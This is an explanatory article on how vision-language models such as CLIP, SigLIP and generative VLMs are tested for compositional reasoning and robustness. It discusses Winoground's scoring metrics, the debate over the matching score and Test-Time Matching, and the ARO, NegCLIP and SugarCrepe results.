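# Compositional reasoning and robustness tests for vision-language models

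## What vision-language models do and what these tests measure

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that relates images and text. People use VLMs to search photographs by description, caption pictures, ask questions about a chart or a street scene, and check whether a generated image matches the request. Much of this work needs only recognition. A search for "dog on a beach" succeeds if the model can spot a dog and a beach. Recognition is not enough when the same things can be arranged in more than one way. For example, a model can't tell a dog chasing a man from a man chasing a dog just by recognizing the dog and the man.

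Compositional tests check whether a model matches attributes, relations and numbers to the right objects. Robustness tests check whether a model's answers are affected by changes that shouldn't matter, such as changes to the image, the question or the source of the data. The score on either kind of test depends on how the tester obtains it from the model, which in turn depends on the model's design.

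### Dual encoders

A dual encoder consists of two separate networks. One turns an image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers; the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP scores a match by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors after scaling each to length one:

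$$s(i,t)=\frac{i\cdot t}{\|i\|\,\|t\|}$$

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Neither network has access to the other's input, so a photo library needs encoding only once and search takes little compute. But because the image vector is computed without the caption, it has to contain any detail that a caption's accuracy might depend on.

The training method is contrastive. From a batch of N real pairs one can form N × N pairings, of which N are right and N² − N are wrong, and training pushes the similarity of the right ones up and of the wrong ones down. For image number i the quantity to minimise is

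$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ik}$ is the similarity between image i and caption k, and τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply small differences in similarity count. The same formula also runs from captions to images, and CLIP's loss averages the two directions. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions to beat. SigLIP, a later dual encoder, drops the contest within the batch and treats each pairing as a separate yes-or-no decision, which according to Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, works better with small batches.

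This training task is fairly easy, because nearly all of those 32,767 captions describe something else and a model can rule them out by their nouns. It rarely needs to work out who is chasing whom. Radford and colleagues chose the method partly because it was easy. They had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. That network learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted the caption's words without their order. Switching the simpler network to the contrastive task made it another four times as efficient.

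### Generative VLMs and three ways of scoring them

A generative VLM is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides the design into a visual encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors. The model can therefore combine the vectors with the question before it answers. It doesn't provide a ready-made similarity score, so a tester who wants to measure how well a caption fits an image has to construct one. There are three common ways to do this.

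In prompted choice, the simplest method, the tester gives the model an image, a question and a fixed set of answers, and records which answer it chooses. *TIFA* (2023), a method for checking generated images against their prompts, selects the listed answer with the highest probability given the image and the question. If a model returns only text, without probabilities, the tester identifies the choice from the reply.

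Caption likelihood skips the question and computes how probable the caption would be as the model's own output. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so for a caption t of m tokens and an image i the score is a product:

$$P(t\mid i)=\prod_{k=1}^{m}P(t_k\mid t_{<k},\,i)$$

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, used this score on nine benchmarks and examined its main weakness, the language prior. This is an expectation learned from text or common cases that can decide an answer without the image. In their example, a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen, but the caption "People are cooking in a kitchen" has an advantage regardless of the photograph because it is a more common sort of sentence. They propose dividing $P(t\mid i)$ by $P(t)^{\alpha}$, where $P(t)$ is the caption's probability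 without any particular image and α runs from 0 (keep the prior) to 1 (remove it). They estimate $P(t)$ by feeding the model images of pure noise. The best α varies with the benchmark, but tuning it for each one also fits the score to the test.

Scoring a caption by the probability of a "yes" answer is a compromise between caption likelihood and prompted choice. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) puts the caption inside a question, "Does this figure show …?", and measures the probability that the model answers "Yes". Because the caption is now part of the input, an unusual sentence should no longer lose points merely for being unusual. *DEPICT* (2026) uses the same prompt for one part of its score. Like caption likelihood, this method requires access to the model's probabilities, while prompted choice can work from the text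 of a reply.

### Two senses of compositionality

Compositionality means understanding a whole from its parts and the way they are combined, but the literature uses the word for several abilities. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the long dispute over whether neural networks are compositional to this ambiguity. It also notes that the principle alone excludes nothing, since even a system that stored every sentence as a single unit with its own meaning would not formally violate it. Test designers therefore have to specify which behaviour they expect, and two behaviours matter most for VLMs.

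Compositional reasoning includes telling apart different arrangements of known parts and handling combinations never seen in training, which linguists call systematicity. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of the first, retold in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), is that anyone who has the rules to understand "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John". Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) measured systematicity in dual encoders in *CREPE*. They parsed the captions of three public training sets to list every object, attribute and relation, and every combination such as "black dog" or "man hugs child". Then they sorted test captions into three groups: those whose combinations all appeared in the training set, those whose parts all appeared but in at least one new combination, and those with at least one new part. When new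 combinations dominated the test, the rate at which the model ranked the right caption first fell by up to 12%. The method requires the training data, so outsiders can't say with confidence which combinations are new to a model whose developer keeps its data secret.

A model can have one of the two abilities without the other. A model that only detects "purple" and "banana" will match an image of a purple banana to its caption even if its training data contained no purple bananas, because the color can belong to only one object. The same model may mix up which color belongs to which object when shown a red cube beside a blue sphere, even if its training data contained many red cubes and blue spheres.

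### A caption as the sum of its words

The red cube and the blue sphere show exactly how such a failure arises. Suppose a text encoder gives each word a vector and adds them up. Let red be (1,0,0,0), blue (0,1,0,0), cube (0,0,1,0) and sphere (0,0,0,1). Then "red cube, blue sphere" has the vector (1,1,1,1). So does "blue cube, red sphere", since the same four vectors go into the sum and addition ignores order. The choice of numbers is irrelevant. Call the two caption vectors $t_A$ and $t_B$. For any image vector v, the difference between the two scores is in proportion to

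$$v\cdot(t_A-t_B)=v\cdot 0=0$$

No photograph can separate the captions, and neither can a better image encoder.

Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, make the same point with the example of a smart girl who sees a gray elephant, and they also show how much information a sum of word vectors preserves. If we add random vectors for six words, each with 1,000 entries that are either +1 or −1, the dot product of the sum with the vector for "girl" is near 1,000 if "girl" was among the six and near 0 if it was not. The sum is thus a good record of which words occurred, and it loses only the information about which words go together. Researchers call such a representation a bag of words. It lacks binding, which means assigning each attribute or role to the right object in a scene with several objects.

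CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, which processes words together with their positions, but when CLIP matches images to captions, it behaves much as if it simply added word vectors. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP images of two objects, each with a correct caption and a caption with the attributes swapped. It chose correctly 56% of the time on simple coloured shapes and 51% and 50% on two sets of rendered animals, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained simple linear classifiers on the vectors for the coloured shapes to name the colour of one given object from eight options. These reached 96% from image vectors and 100% from caption vectors. Classifiers still reached 66% and 85% with encoders deliberately trained to register attributes without attaching them to objects, so the raw figures somewhat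 overstate how well CLIP's vectors record which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP's scores are still higher. Much of this information is present in both the image and caption vectors, but CLIP's comparison of the two fails to use it.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can represent basic image content and also represent any one of binding, spatial relations or negation. Their argument about binding depends on a lemma that the vector for a two-object image must be a sum of the two single-object vectors. They derive the lemma by looking for the vector closest to the image's own objects and farthest from all others. But their original condition requires only that an image score higher with captions of objects it contains than with captions of objects it lacks. A vector slightly different from the sum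 also meets that condition, and the small difference could record which attributes belong to which object. Koishigarina and her co-authors also improved CLIP's matching with a single linear transformation of the caption vectors, which still represents each image and each caption as one vector. The proof seems to be better evidence that binding is awkward to represent in such a space than that it is impossible.

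### Wrong captions that are nearly right

To test whether a model binds, a tester needs wrong captions that the model cannot rule out by recognition alone. Ma and colleagues give the example of an image of a plant inside a yellow vase on top of a black television. If no other caption in the collection mentions a plant and a television, choosing the right one is weak evidence of binding. A hard negative is a caption that differs only slightly from the right one but is wrong, such as "man inside a yellow vase on top of a black television". CREPE makes hard negatives by replacing one part, swapping two parts of the same type, or using negation.

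Making them is harder than it looks, because the altered caption has to be false. If a dog is white and furry and the annotator wrote down only "white", then replacing "white" with "furry" produces another true caption, and the test will mark a correct model wrong. A hard positive is the deliberate version of that accident: a reworded caption that is still true of the image. A foil, as the word is used here, changes the picture as well. It is an image with its caption, made from an original pair by changing one detail. (Some papers, CREPE among them, use "foil" for the altered words alone.)

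### Robustness

Robustness tests cover four kinds of change. A corruption degrades or transforms the image, for example by blurring it, adding noise or resizing it. Harmless rewording changes the phrasing of the caption or question but keeps its meaning and the image the same. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. An adversarial perturbation, unlike a corruption, is a change to the input chosen to make the model fail.

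Corruptions and adversarial perturbations can look alike on the screen, yet they measure different things. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), the paper behind a standard corruption test for image classifiers with 15 corruption types at five severities, sets the two definitions side by side. For a classifier f, an image x with label y, and a range C of corruptions c, they are in essence

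$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|<b}P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

The left-hand expression is an average over accidental damage, while the right-hand one is the worst result an attacker can cause with a change δ smaller than some limit b. A good average doesn't guarantee a good worst case. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites work showing that networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

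Distribution shift tests differ from the others because they usually compare accuracy on two collections of items, rather than on original and altered versions of the same item. Distribution shift also overlaps with compositionality, because a test set full of combinations absent from the training data is itself a distribution shift.

### When the answer must change and when it must stay

A compositional test changes the meaning of the input and checks that the model's answer changes with it, while a robustness test alters the input without changing its meaning and checks that the answer stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought both kinds of test from software testing to language models, calling them "directional expectation" and "invariance" tests. Models can only be expected to keep the same answer up to a point, because enough blurring removes the evidence for the right answer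 from an image.

A model can easily meet either demand alone. One that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly invariant, and one that reverses its verdict at any edit will catch every swapped caption. The word-sum encoder gives "red cube, blue sphere" and "blue sphere, red cube" the same vector, which is correct because they mean the same thing. But it ignores word order, so it also gives that vector to "blue cube, red sphere", which means something different. Its stability under rewording is therefore no sign of understanding, and a tester who used only hard positives or only hard negatives could not tell whether a model understood the captions.

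A test result is easier to interpret when compared with chance level, the score that guessing would reach. Chance level depends on the scoring rule. It is 50% when a model chooses between two captions for one image. Some tests use items with two images and two captions and report a group score, the share of items in which the model scores both correct pairings above both wrong ones. If the four scores are random, 4 of their 24 possible orders meet this condition, so chance is one in six, or 16.7%. A score of 30% is therefore well above chance as a group score but well below chance on a two-way choice.

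The blind baseline is the score a model reaches without access to the image, and it can be far above chance. Lin, Chen and their colleagues note that language-only models could largely solve early benchmarks for answering questions about pictures, because the questions gave the answers away. If chance is 50% and a blind model scores 75%, a VLM that scores 80% has shown much less use of the image than its 30-point lead over chance suggests.

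A single average accuracy can hide failures of binding and robustness. Suppose a test has 1,000 two-way questions, of which 900 need only recognition and 100 need binding. A model with perfect recognition but no ability to bind would get the 900 right and guess about half of the rest correctly, scoring 95%. Something similar happens in practice, where retrieval scores on ordinary caption collections change little when the word order is shuffled. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) points to a similar case in image classification, where BagNet does surprisingly well on ImageNet even though it processes only small patches of the picture and uses hardly any information about layout. Averages can also hide a lack of robustness. A model that scores 80% on both a set of questions and a reworded version may have given the same answers each time, or it may have gone from right to wrong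 on 20% of the questions and from wrong to right on another 20%. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to score each original question together with its altered version.

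## Winoground: matching captions that use the same words in a different order

An encoder that only adds up word vectors can't tell "red cube, blue sphere" from "blue cube, red sphere". *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests for this weakness with 400 items, each containing two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, and each describes one of the images. In one item the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model can't match these captions to their images just by recognising plants and lightbulbs, because both images contain both.

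Four annotators with experience in computational linguistics and vision-language research wrote the captions and searched the Getty Images library for matching pictures. An item qualified if the annotators preferred the correct pairings to the swapped ones and if the captions contained the same words, or at least the same morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words). The morpheme condition allows pairs such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present".

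In 141 items, the swap moves objects, as in "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". In 233, it moves a verb, adjective, preposition or adverb, as in "a person sits and a dog stands" and "a person stands and a dog sits". The other 26 swap both kinds of element or change a word's part of speech, as in "fire truck" and "truck fire".

### Three scores and their chance levels

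The model scores all four pairings of an image with a caption. Let $s_{ij}$ be its score for image i with caption j, so that $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ belong to the right pairings. Thrush and colleagues report three percentages:

- The text score is the share of items in which each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other caption: $s_{11}>s_{12}$ and $s_{22}>s_{21}$.
- The image score is the share in which each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image: $s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$.
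- The group score is the share in which all four of these comparisons come out right.

If the four scores are independent random numbers, the chance of passing both comparisons in the text score is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because the two comparisons have no number in common. The same is true of the image score. The chance of passing the group score is 1/6, because $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ must be the two largest of the four numbers, which is one of six equally likely pairs. It is higher than 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 because the text and image comparisons use the same four numbers. An item with random scores that passes the text comparisons will therefore also pass the image comparisons two times in three.

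The word-sum encoder can't separate captions with identical words, so it would fail all three tests on every item with such captions and do worse than random scoring.

The models of 2022 did badly. Thrush and colleagues tested 17 versions of 11 models, and none of them reached chance on the image score or the group score. This is a selection, in percent:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
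| Crowdworkers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| LXMERT | 19.25 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

CLIP is the only dual encoder in the table. The others have layers that process the image and the caption together, but this alone didn't get them above chance. On the lightbulb item, every model failed except the large version of ViLLA, which passed by a margin of 0.00013.

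The human figures come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. At least ten people judged each of the 1,600 pairings, and the share who said yes served as the human $s_{ij}$. The human group score of 85.5 is therefore computed from pooled votes and doesn't measure how often a typical person would succeed when shown the whole item.

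### How a fixed preference pushes scores below chance

CLIP's group score of 8% is too low to be bad luck, but it doesn't show that CLIP tends to favour the wrong pairings. With 400 items, scoring the pairs at random would give a group score within about four points of 16.7% in 95% of attempts.

To see why, it helps to split the four scores into parts, as Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, do. Any four scores have exactly one decomposition of this form:

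$$\begin{aligned}s_{11}&=\mu+r+c+h &\qquad s_{12}&=\mu+r-c-h\\ s_{21}&=\mu-r+c-h &\qquad s_{22}&=\mu-r-c+h\end{aligned}$$

Here μ is the average score, r is a fixed preference for image 1 whatever the caption (or for image 2, if r is negative), and c is a fixed preference for caption 1 whatever the image. Only h depends on which caption goes with which image. It is positive when the two correct pairings have a higher total score than the two wrong ones.

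Most terms cancel when these expressions are substituted into the definitions. An item passes the text comparisons when h is greater than |c|, the size of the caption preference, and passes the image comparisons when h is greater than |r|. The group score requires h to be greater than both.

If μ = 0.25, r = 0.05, c = 0 and h = 0.01, the right pairings score 0.31 and 0.21, and the wrong ones 0.29 and 0.19. Each image scores higher with its own caption, so the item passes the text comparisons. But caption 2 scores 0.29 with image 1 and 0.21 with its own image, so the item fails the image comparisons and the group score. If there were 400 such items, with h equal to 0.01 in half of them and −0.01 in the other half, the model would have no tendency towards wrong pairings, but its group score would be 0%.

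In one subset of Winoground items, both images come from the same photo series, usually with the same people and background. In the 2022 results, most models got a group score of 0% on this subset. Thrush and colleagues infer that these models always chose one image regardless of the caption, or one caption regardless of the image.

Anudeep and Poddar looked for the effect directly in five versions of CLIP and SigLIP. Their smallest CLIP model failed the image comparisons on 355 of the 400 items, but h was positive in 213 of those failures (60%). For the other four models, the share was between 61.5% and 64%. These shares are only modestly above chance. A model that paired at random but strongly preferred one image would fail almost every item, and h would still be positive in half of its failures. Over all 400 items, the smallest CLIP model's h was positive in 258, or 64.5%. If h were positive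 only by chance, the probability of a count that high would be about 4 in a billion, so the model's scores contain some information about the right pairing, though not much.

### Items that test something else

Some Winoground items are hard partly for reasons other than composition. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) went through all 400 items and tagged those that needed some other ability or didn't need composition at all. They used six tags, and an item could have more than one.

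| Tag | Items | Example | CLIP's group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not compositional | 30 | "leaves" is a verb in one caption and a noun in the other | 33.33 |
| Ambiguously correct | 46 | "the person with the kids is sitting" is true of both images | 13.04 |
| Visually difficult | 38 | the answer depends on eye colour that is hard to make out | 0.00 |
| Unusual image | 56 | one lollipop is sad and another is surprised | 5.36 |
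| Unusual text | 50 | "the brave" refers to people on a rollercoaster | 10.00 |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | steam shows which cup was filled first | 3.85 |
| No tag | 171 | "there is a mug in some grass" | 8.19 |

The 171 untagged items are the ones that Diwan and colleagues consider a direct test of composition. Removing the rest doesn't rescue the models. CLIP got 14 of the 171 right, UNITER 12 and LXMERT 7, where random scores would get about 28. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only on the 30 items that need no composition, although a third of 30 items is just ten. (Anyone who compares the two papers should know that Diwan and colleagues describe the text and image scores the other way round. Their human figures, however, follow the original labels.)

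The re-analysis also found differences between models that the low group scores had hidden. Diwan and colleagues pooled all 800 images and had each model rank them for every caption. CLIP put the right image in its top ten for 81.3% of captions, and LXMERT for only 26.5%. Much of the time, then, LXMERT couldn't find pictures of roughly the right things, so its failure on Winoground is weak evidence of a problem with composition in particular. One plausible explanation they give is that LXMERT was trained on about 180,000 different images and CLIP on 400 million.

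They then tested whether CLIP's text encoder was causing the low scores. They generated paraphrases of each caption, such as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen" for "a human viewing a cat on a screen". A small classifier given only CLIP's caption vectors matched a caption with its own paraphrase, rather than with a paraphrase of the swapped caption, over 80% of the time on new items. But adding the paraphrases to the task of matching captions with images raised CLIP's group score only from 9.50% to 9.75%. Apparently, CLIP's text encoder captures the difference between the two captions, but CLIP has trouble connecting that difference with the image. Koishigarina and her co-authors later reached much the same conclusion using coloured shapes.

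The ambiguous items also affect the human baseline of 85.5, which is probably an underestimate. A careful person who sees one pairing at a time should accept a caption for both images if it is true of both, but the scoring counts a tie as a failure. All ten crowdworkers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" both for the picture of a child looking through a magnifying glass and for the picture of a child merely holding one. Thrush and colleagues expect that people would score substantially higher if they saw both images and both captions together.

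### The matching score

In 2025 the definition of the group score itself came under attack. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that it systematically underestimates what models can do, and they propose to score the item as a whole. There are only two ways to pair two images with two captions one-to-one. An item passes their matching score if the right way has the higher total:

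$$s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$$

In the decomposition above, this is just the condition that h is positive. With random scores each total is equally likely to be higher, so chance is 1/2. (For three images and three captions the gap is much wider: chance is 1/6 for the matching score and 1/60 for the group score.)

The two scores can disagree about the same four numbers. Suppose a model produces these:

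| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Image 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Image 1 scores 0.31 with caption 2 but 0.30 with its own caption, so the item fails the text score. Caption 2 scores 0.31 with image 1 but 0.25 with its own image, so the item also fails the image score, and therefore the group score. It passes the matching score because the right pairings add up to 0.55 and the wrong ones to 0.51. Here h is 0.01, while the fixed preferences have sizes of 0.04 for image 1 and 0.015 for caption 2.

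Zhu and colleagues also describe SimpleMatch, a method for turning a pass under their score into a pass under the old one. It selects the pairing with the higher total, then trains the model on that pairing until the model has memorised it. If the pairing is correct, the retrained model will pass all four of the original comparisons. The following table shows their Winoground results, in percent, for models including GPT-4.1, a generative VLM from OpenAI, and SmolVLM, a very small generative VLM. The last column shows results for a further training method discussed below.

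| Model | Group score | Matching score | After Test-Time Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | 65.44 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 | 72.50 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | 69.50 | 72.75 |
| SmolVLM-256M | 7.25 | 61.75 | 63.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | not tested |

*Test-Time Matching* describes the difference between the first two columns as an improvement, from 10.25 to 67 for SigLIP-B16 and from 69.75 to 91.38 for GPT-4.1. On this basis, it claims that SigLIP-B16 surpasses all earlier results and that GPT-4.1 is the first model to surpass human performance on Winoground. The paper was published with both claims in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

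There is a good case for the matching score. Thrush and colleagues introduced their task as matching two images and two captions correctly, which is what the matching score measures. A model's general tendency to give one photograph higher scores is unrelated to whether it can tell who is kissing whom. A measure on which random numbers beat CLIP is also hard to interpret, because CLIP's scores do contain information about the right pairing.

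The increase from 10.25 to 67 comes mostly from a change of metric, because random guessing would score about 50 on the new one.

 

SigLIP's 10.25 is a group score, with a chance level of 16.7, and its 67 is a matching score, with a chance level of 50. Both are computed from the same four numbers per item. The memorising step doesn't make the 67 comparable with the 10.25, because a model can memorise a wrong pairing as easily as a right one. Zhu and colleagues note that this step raises the expected group score of random guessing from 1/6 to 1/2. With the same method, CLIP-B16 reaches 60, just above the previous record of 58.75, which GPT-4V set under the ordinary group score with prompt tuning.

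A second objection is that the matching score relies on a fact the original comparisons don't use, that each caption belongs to exactly one image. In the worked example, the model gives image 1 the wrong caption. The item passes only because the two scores for image 2, 0.25 and 0.20, are further apart, and the one-to-one rule lets that larger difference decide both pairings. Someone searching a photo library with a single caption has no second caption to rule out a wrong match.

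Anudeep and Poddar measured how often a model's fixed preference for one image matters. They removed from each image vector its component along the average of the two caption vectors. This removes the preference without changing which caption scores higher for either image, and they proved that the group score then equals the text score. For SigLIP-base, the group score rises from 10.25% to 33%. (This is apparently the same model as SigLIP-B16, which has the same original group score.) Its matching score is 67.25%, which is 57 points above the original group score. About 23 of those points come from ignoring a preference for one image. The other 34 come from items that the matching score counts as correct even though the model chose the wrong caption for one of the two images. Random scores would produce such items 25% of the time.

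The 23-point difference supports Zhu and colleagues' complaint about the group score, although chance also rises from 16.7% to 25% without the image preference. The 34-point difference is weaker evidence of hidden ability, because a model that picks the wrong caption for a photograph has made a mistake a user would notice, even if it could have corrected the mistake with the help of a second photograph.

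The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument, because it sets GPT-4.1's matching score of 91.38 against the crowdworkers' group score of 85.5. On the group score, GPT-4.1 is still almost 16 points behind. Every item that counts as correct under the group score also counts as correct under the matching score, so the crowdworkers' matching score is at least 85.5 and could be much higher. It can be calculated from their votes on the 1,600 pairings.

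A rough correction for guessing supports the same conclusion. Suppose a model or person knows the answer to a share p of the items and guesses the rest, so that the score is p + (1 − p) × chance. Then p is 0.83 both for GPT-4.1, which scored 91.38 with chance at 50, and for the crowdworkers, who scored 85.5 with chance at 16.7. GPT-4.1's six-point lead disappears under this assumption, though the assumption is crude, particularly for people.

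### Training on the test items

Zhu and colleagues' second proposal, Test-Time Matching, does change the model. It trains the model further on the test items themselves, without their correct answers:

1. For each item, the model computes the totals of the two possible pairings, and the method takes the higher one as a provisional answer.
2. It keeps only the items in which the two totals differ by more than a threshold, at first roughly 15% to 30% of them.
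3. It trains the model on these provisional answers as if they were correct.
4. It lowers the threshold and repeats the process with the updated model, until the training set covers more than 90% of the items.

The threshold has to start high. When Zhu and colleagues started with a low threshold and raised it, the model learned its own mistakes in the first round and didn't improve. Lowering it from a high start over ten rounds raised SigLIP-B16's matching score from 67 to 72.5. This is a real gain, unlike the jump from 10.25, because both figures use the same metric.

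However, this gain is for a model that has trained on the test images and captions, so it is weaker evidence about the original model. A few points of improvement could also partly reflect the choice of settings. Zhu and colleagues chose different starting thresholds for different models and datasets, and they report that they sometimes went outside their usual range because it gave better results. On Winoground, though, SigLIP-B16 improved with all three starting thresholds they compared.

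The method doesn't depend entirely on the one-to-one rule. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial words with one image and four captions per item, the matching score is the same as ordinary accuracy, and training still raised it by up to 85.7% in relative terms. Zhu and colleagues also mixed all of Winoground's images and captions into one pool, so that the model no longer knew which four belonged together. The best one-to-one assignment over the whole pool was right for 44.38% of images with SigLIP-B16, and training raised this to 46.78%. (They report similar patterns on two other tests with paired images and captions, MMVP-VLM and ColorSwap.)

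### Newer models

A literature search found no Winoground score for any frontier model released in 2026. The most recent figures, from Anudeep and Poddar, cover older models. The best dual encoder they tested, a larger SigLIP, has a group score of 12.25%. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a generative VLM that they scored by the probability of a "yes" answer, has a group score of 30.0% and a text score of 46.75%.

Some models, including GPT-5 when Zhu and colleagues ran their tests, don't provide the probabilities of their answers. They used GPT-4.1 because it was the most recent GPT model available to them that did. A tester can still ask a model that doesn't provide them for a plain yes or no on each pairing, but this changes the chance level again. With only two possible scores per pairing, an item passes the group score only if the model says yes to both right pairings and no to both wrong ones, which random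 answers would do one time in 16.

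## ARO and SugarCrepe: tests that change only the caption

Winoground needs a second photograph for every rearranged caption, which is one reason it has only 400 items. Keeping one photograph and changing only the caption is much easier, because a program can write thousands of false captions. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, used this method to build ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a test with more than 50,000 cases. But a caption written by a program can look false even to someone who has never seen the photograph. Most later work on these tests attempts to fix that problem.

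### How ARO works

Two of ARO's four parts use Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 images with lists of their objects, attributes and relations. A program picks two objects that are large enough to recognise, crops the image to them and fills in a caption template. The relation part has 23,937 cases and swaps the objects, so the model must choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribution part has 28,748 cases and swaps the attributes, turning "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door". The program leaves out symmetric relations such as "near", because swapping their objects would produce another true caption.

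The other two parts, COCO Order and Flickr30k Order, use captions from two standard photograph collections. The model must pick the original caption from a set that also includes four reordered versions of it, so chance accuracy is 20% rather than 50%.

These are the scores in percent. The last two rows belong to an attempted remedy, described below.

| | Relation | Attribution | COCO Order | Flickr30k Order |
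|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| CLIP | 59 | 62 | 46 | 59 |
| BLIP | 59 | 88 | 32 | 37 |
| X-VLM | 73 | 87 | 36 | 47 |
| FLAVA | 24 | 73 | 4 | 13 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on COCO | 63 | 65 | 36 | 50 |
| NegCLIP | 81 | 71 | 86 | 91 |

FLAVA scores 24% on relations, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two captions. Something in the captions must be leading it to choose the false one.

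### Retrieval without word order

Models with these weaknesses had done well on retrieval, the task of finding an image's caption in a large collection. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much retrieval depends on word order by shuffling all the words in every caption of the COCO test set, which has 5,000 images. With shuffled captions, BLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 69.0% of the images, down from 81.4%, and CLIP did so for 34.1%, down from 50.3%.

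The researchers describe such losses as marginal, which fits BLIP better than CLIP, since CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers. Still, 34.1% is a high score for captions with their words shuffled, because guessing would almost never find the right caption among those of 5,000 images. Image layout also mattered little. When the researchers cut each image into nine patches and shuffled those instead of the words, BLIP still got 59.4%.

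CLIP's contrastive training is itself a retrieval task, so it too gives a model little reason to learn word order.

### NegCLIP

As a remedy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose adding hard negatives to the training batch. A program makes a new caption from each original by swapping two of its nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases. For example, a caption in which the horse is eating grass and the zebra is drinking water becomes one in which the zebra is eating and the horse is drinking. The batch also includes similar images, drawn from the three nearest neighbours of each original image.

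A batch of N images now has 2N captions, and the quantity to minimise for image i becomes

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\tilde{s}_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where $\tilde{s}_{ik}$ is the similarity between image i and the false version of caption k. The half of the loss that runs from captions to images leaves out the false captions, because they have no matching image.

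Training CLIP from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers fine-tuned it, meaning they continued training the finished model on new data, and called the result NegCLIP. They also fine-tuned a second copy of CLIP on the same COCO data without hard negatives, which makes for a fairer comparison. NegCLIP scored 81% on relations, 18 points above this second copy, and led it by 50 points on COCO Order. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 75% to 72%.

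The results for individual relations are less encouraging. The overall relation score gives every relation equal weight, however many cases it has. "To the left of" and "to the right of" have 7,741 cases each, together about 65% of the relation part, and NegCLIP scored 50% on both. It scored 100% on "eating", "sitting at" and "standing on", where plain CLIP had scored between 57% and 62%. A reader can reject a caption about grass eating a horse without seeing the image, but needs the image to know which side of a table a chair is on. The results are therefore consistent with NegCLIP having learned to recognise implausible captions, although left and right may also be harder to learn.

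### Text-only models beat CLIP

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, tested whether the correct caption could be identified from the text alone. They used two text-only models, Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and another that checks grammar, and had each choose the caption it scored higher. They compared the results with those of 17 versions of CLIP on ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, a test that replaces one part of a caption. The scores are percentages. Chance differs between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

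| Test | Plausibility model | Grammar model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relation | 61.7 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attribution | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| ARO, COCO Order | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| ARO, Flickr30k Order | 63.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| CREPE, replaced part | 43.7 | 18.2 | 27.6 |
| CREPE, swap | 70.8 | 50.9 | 32.7 |
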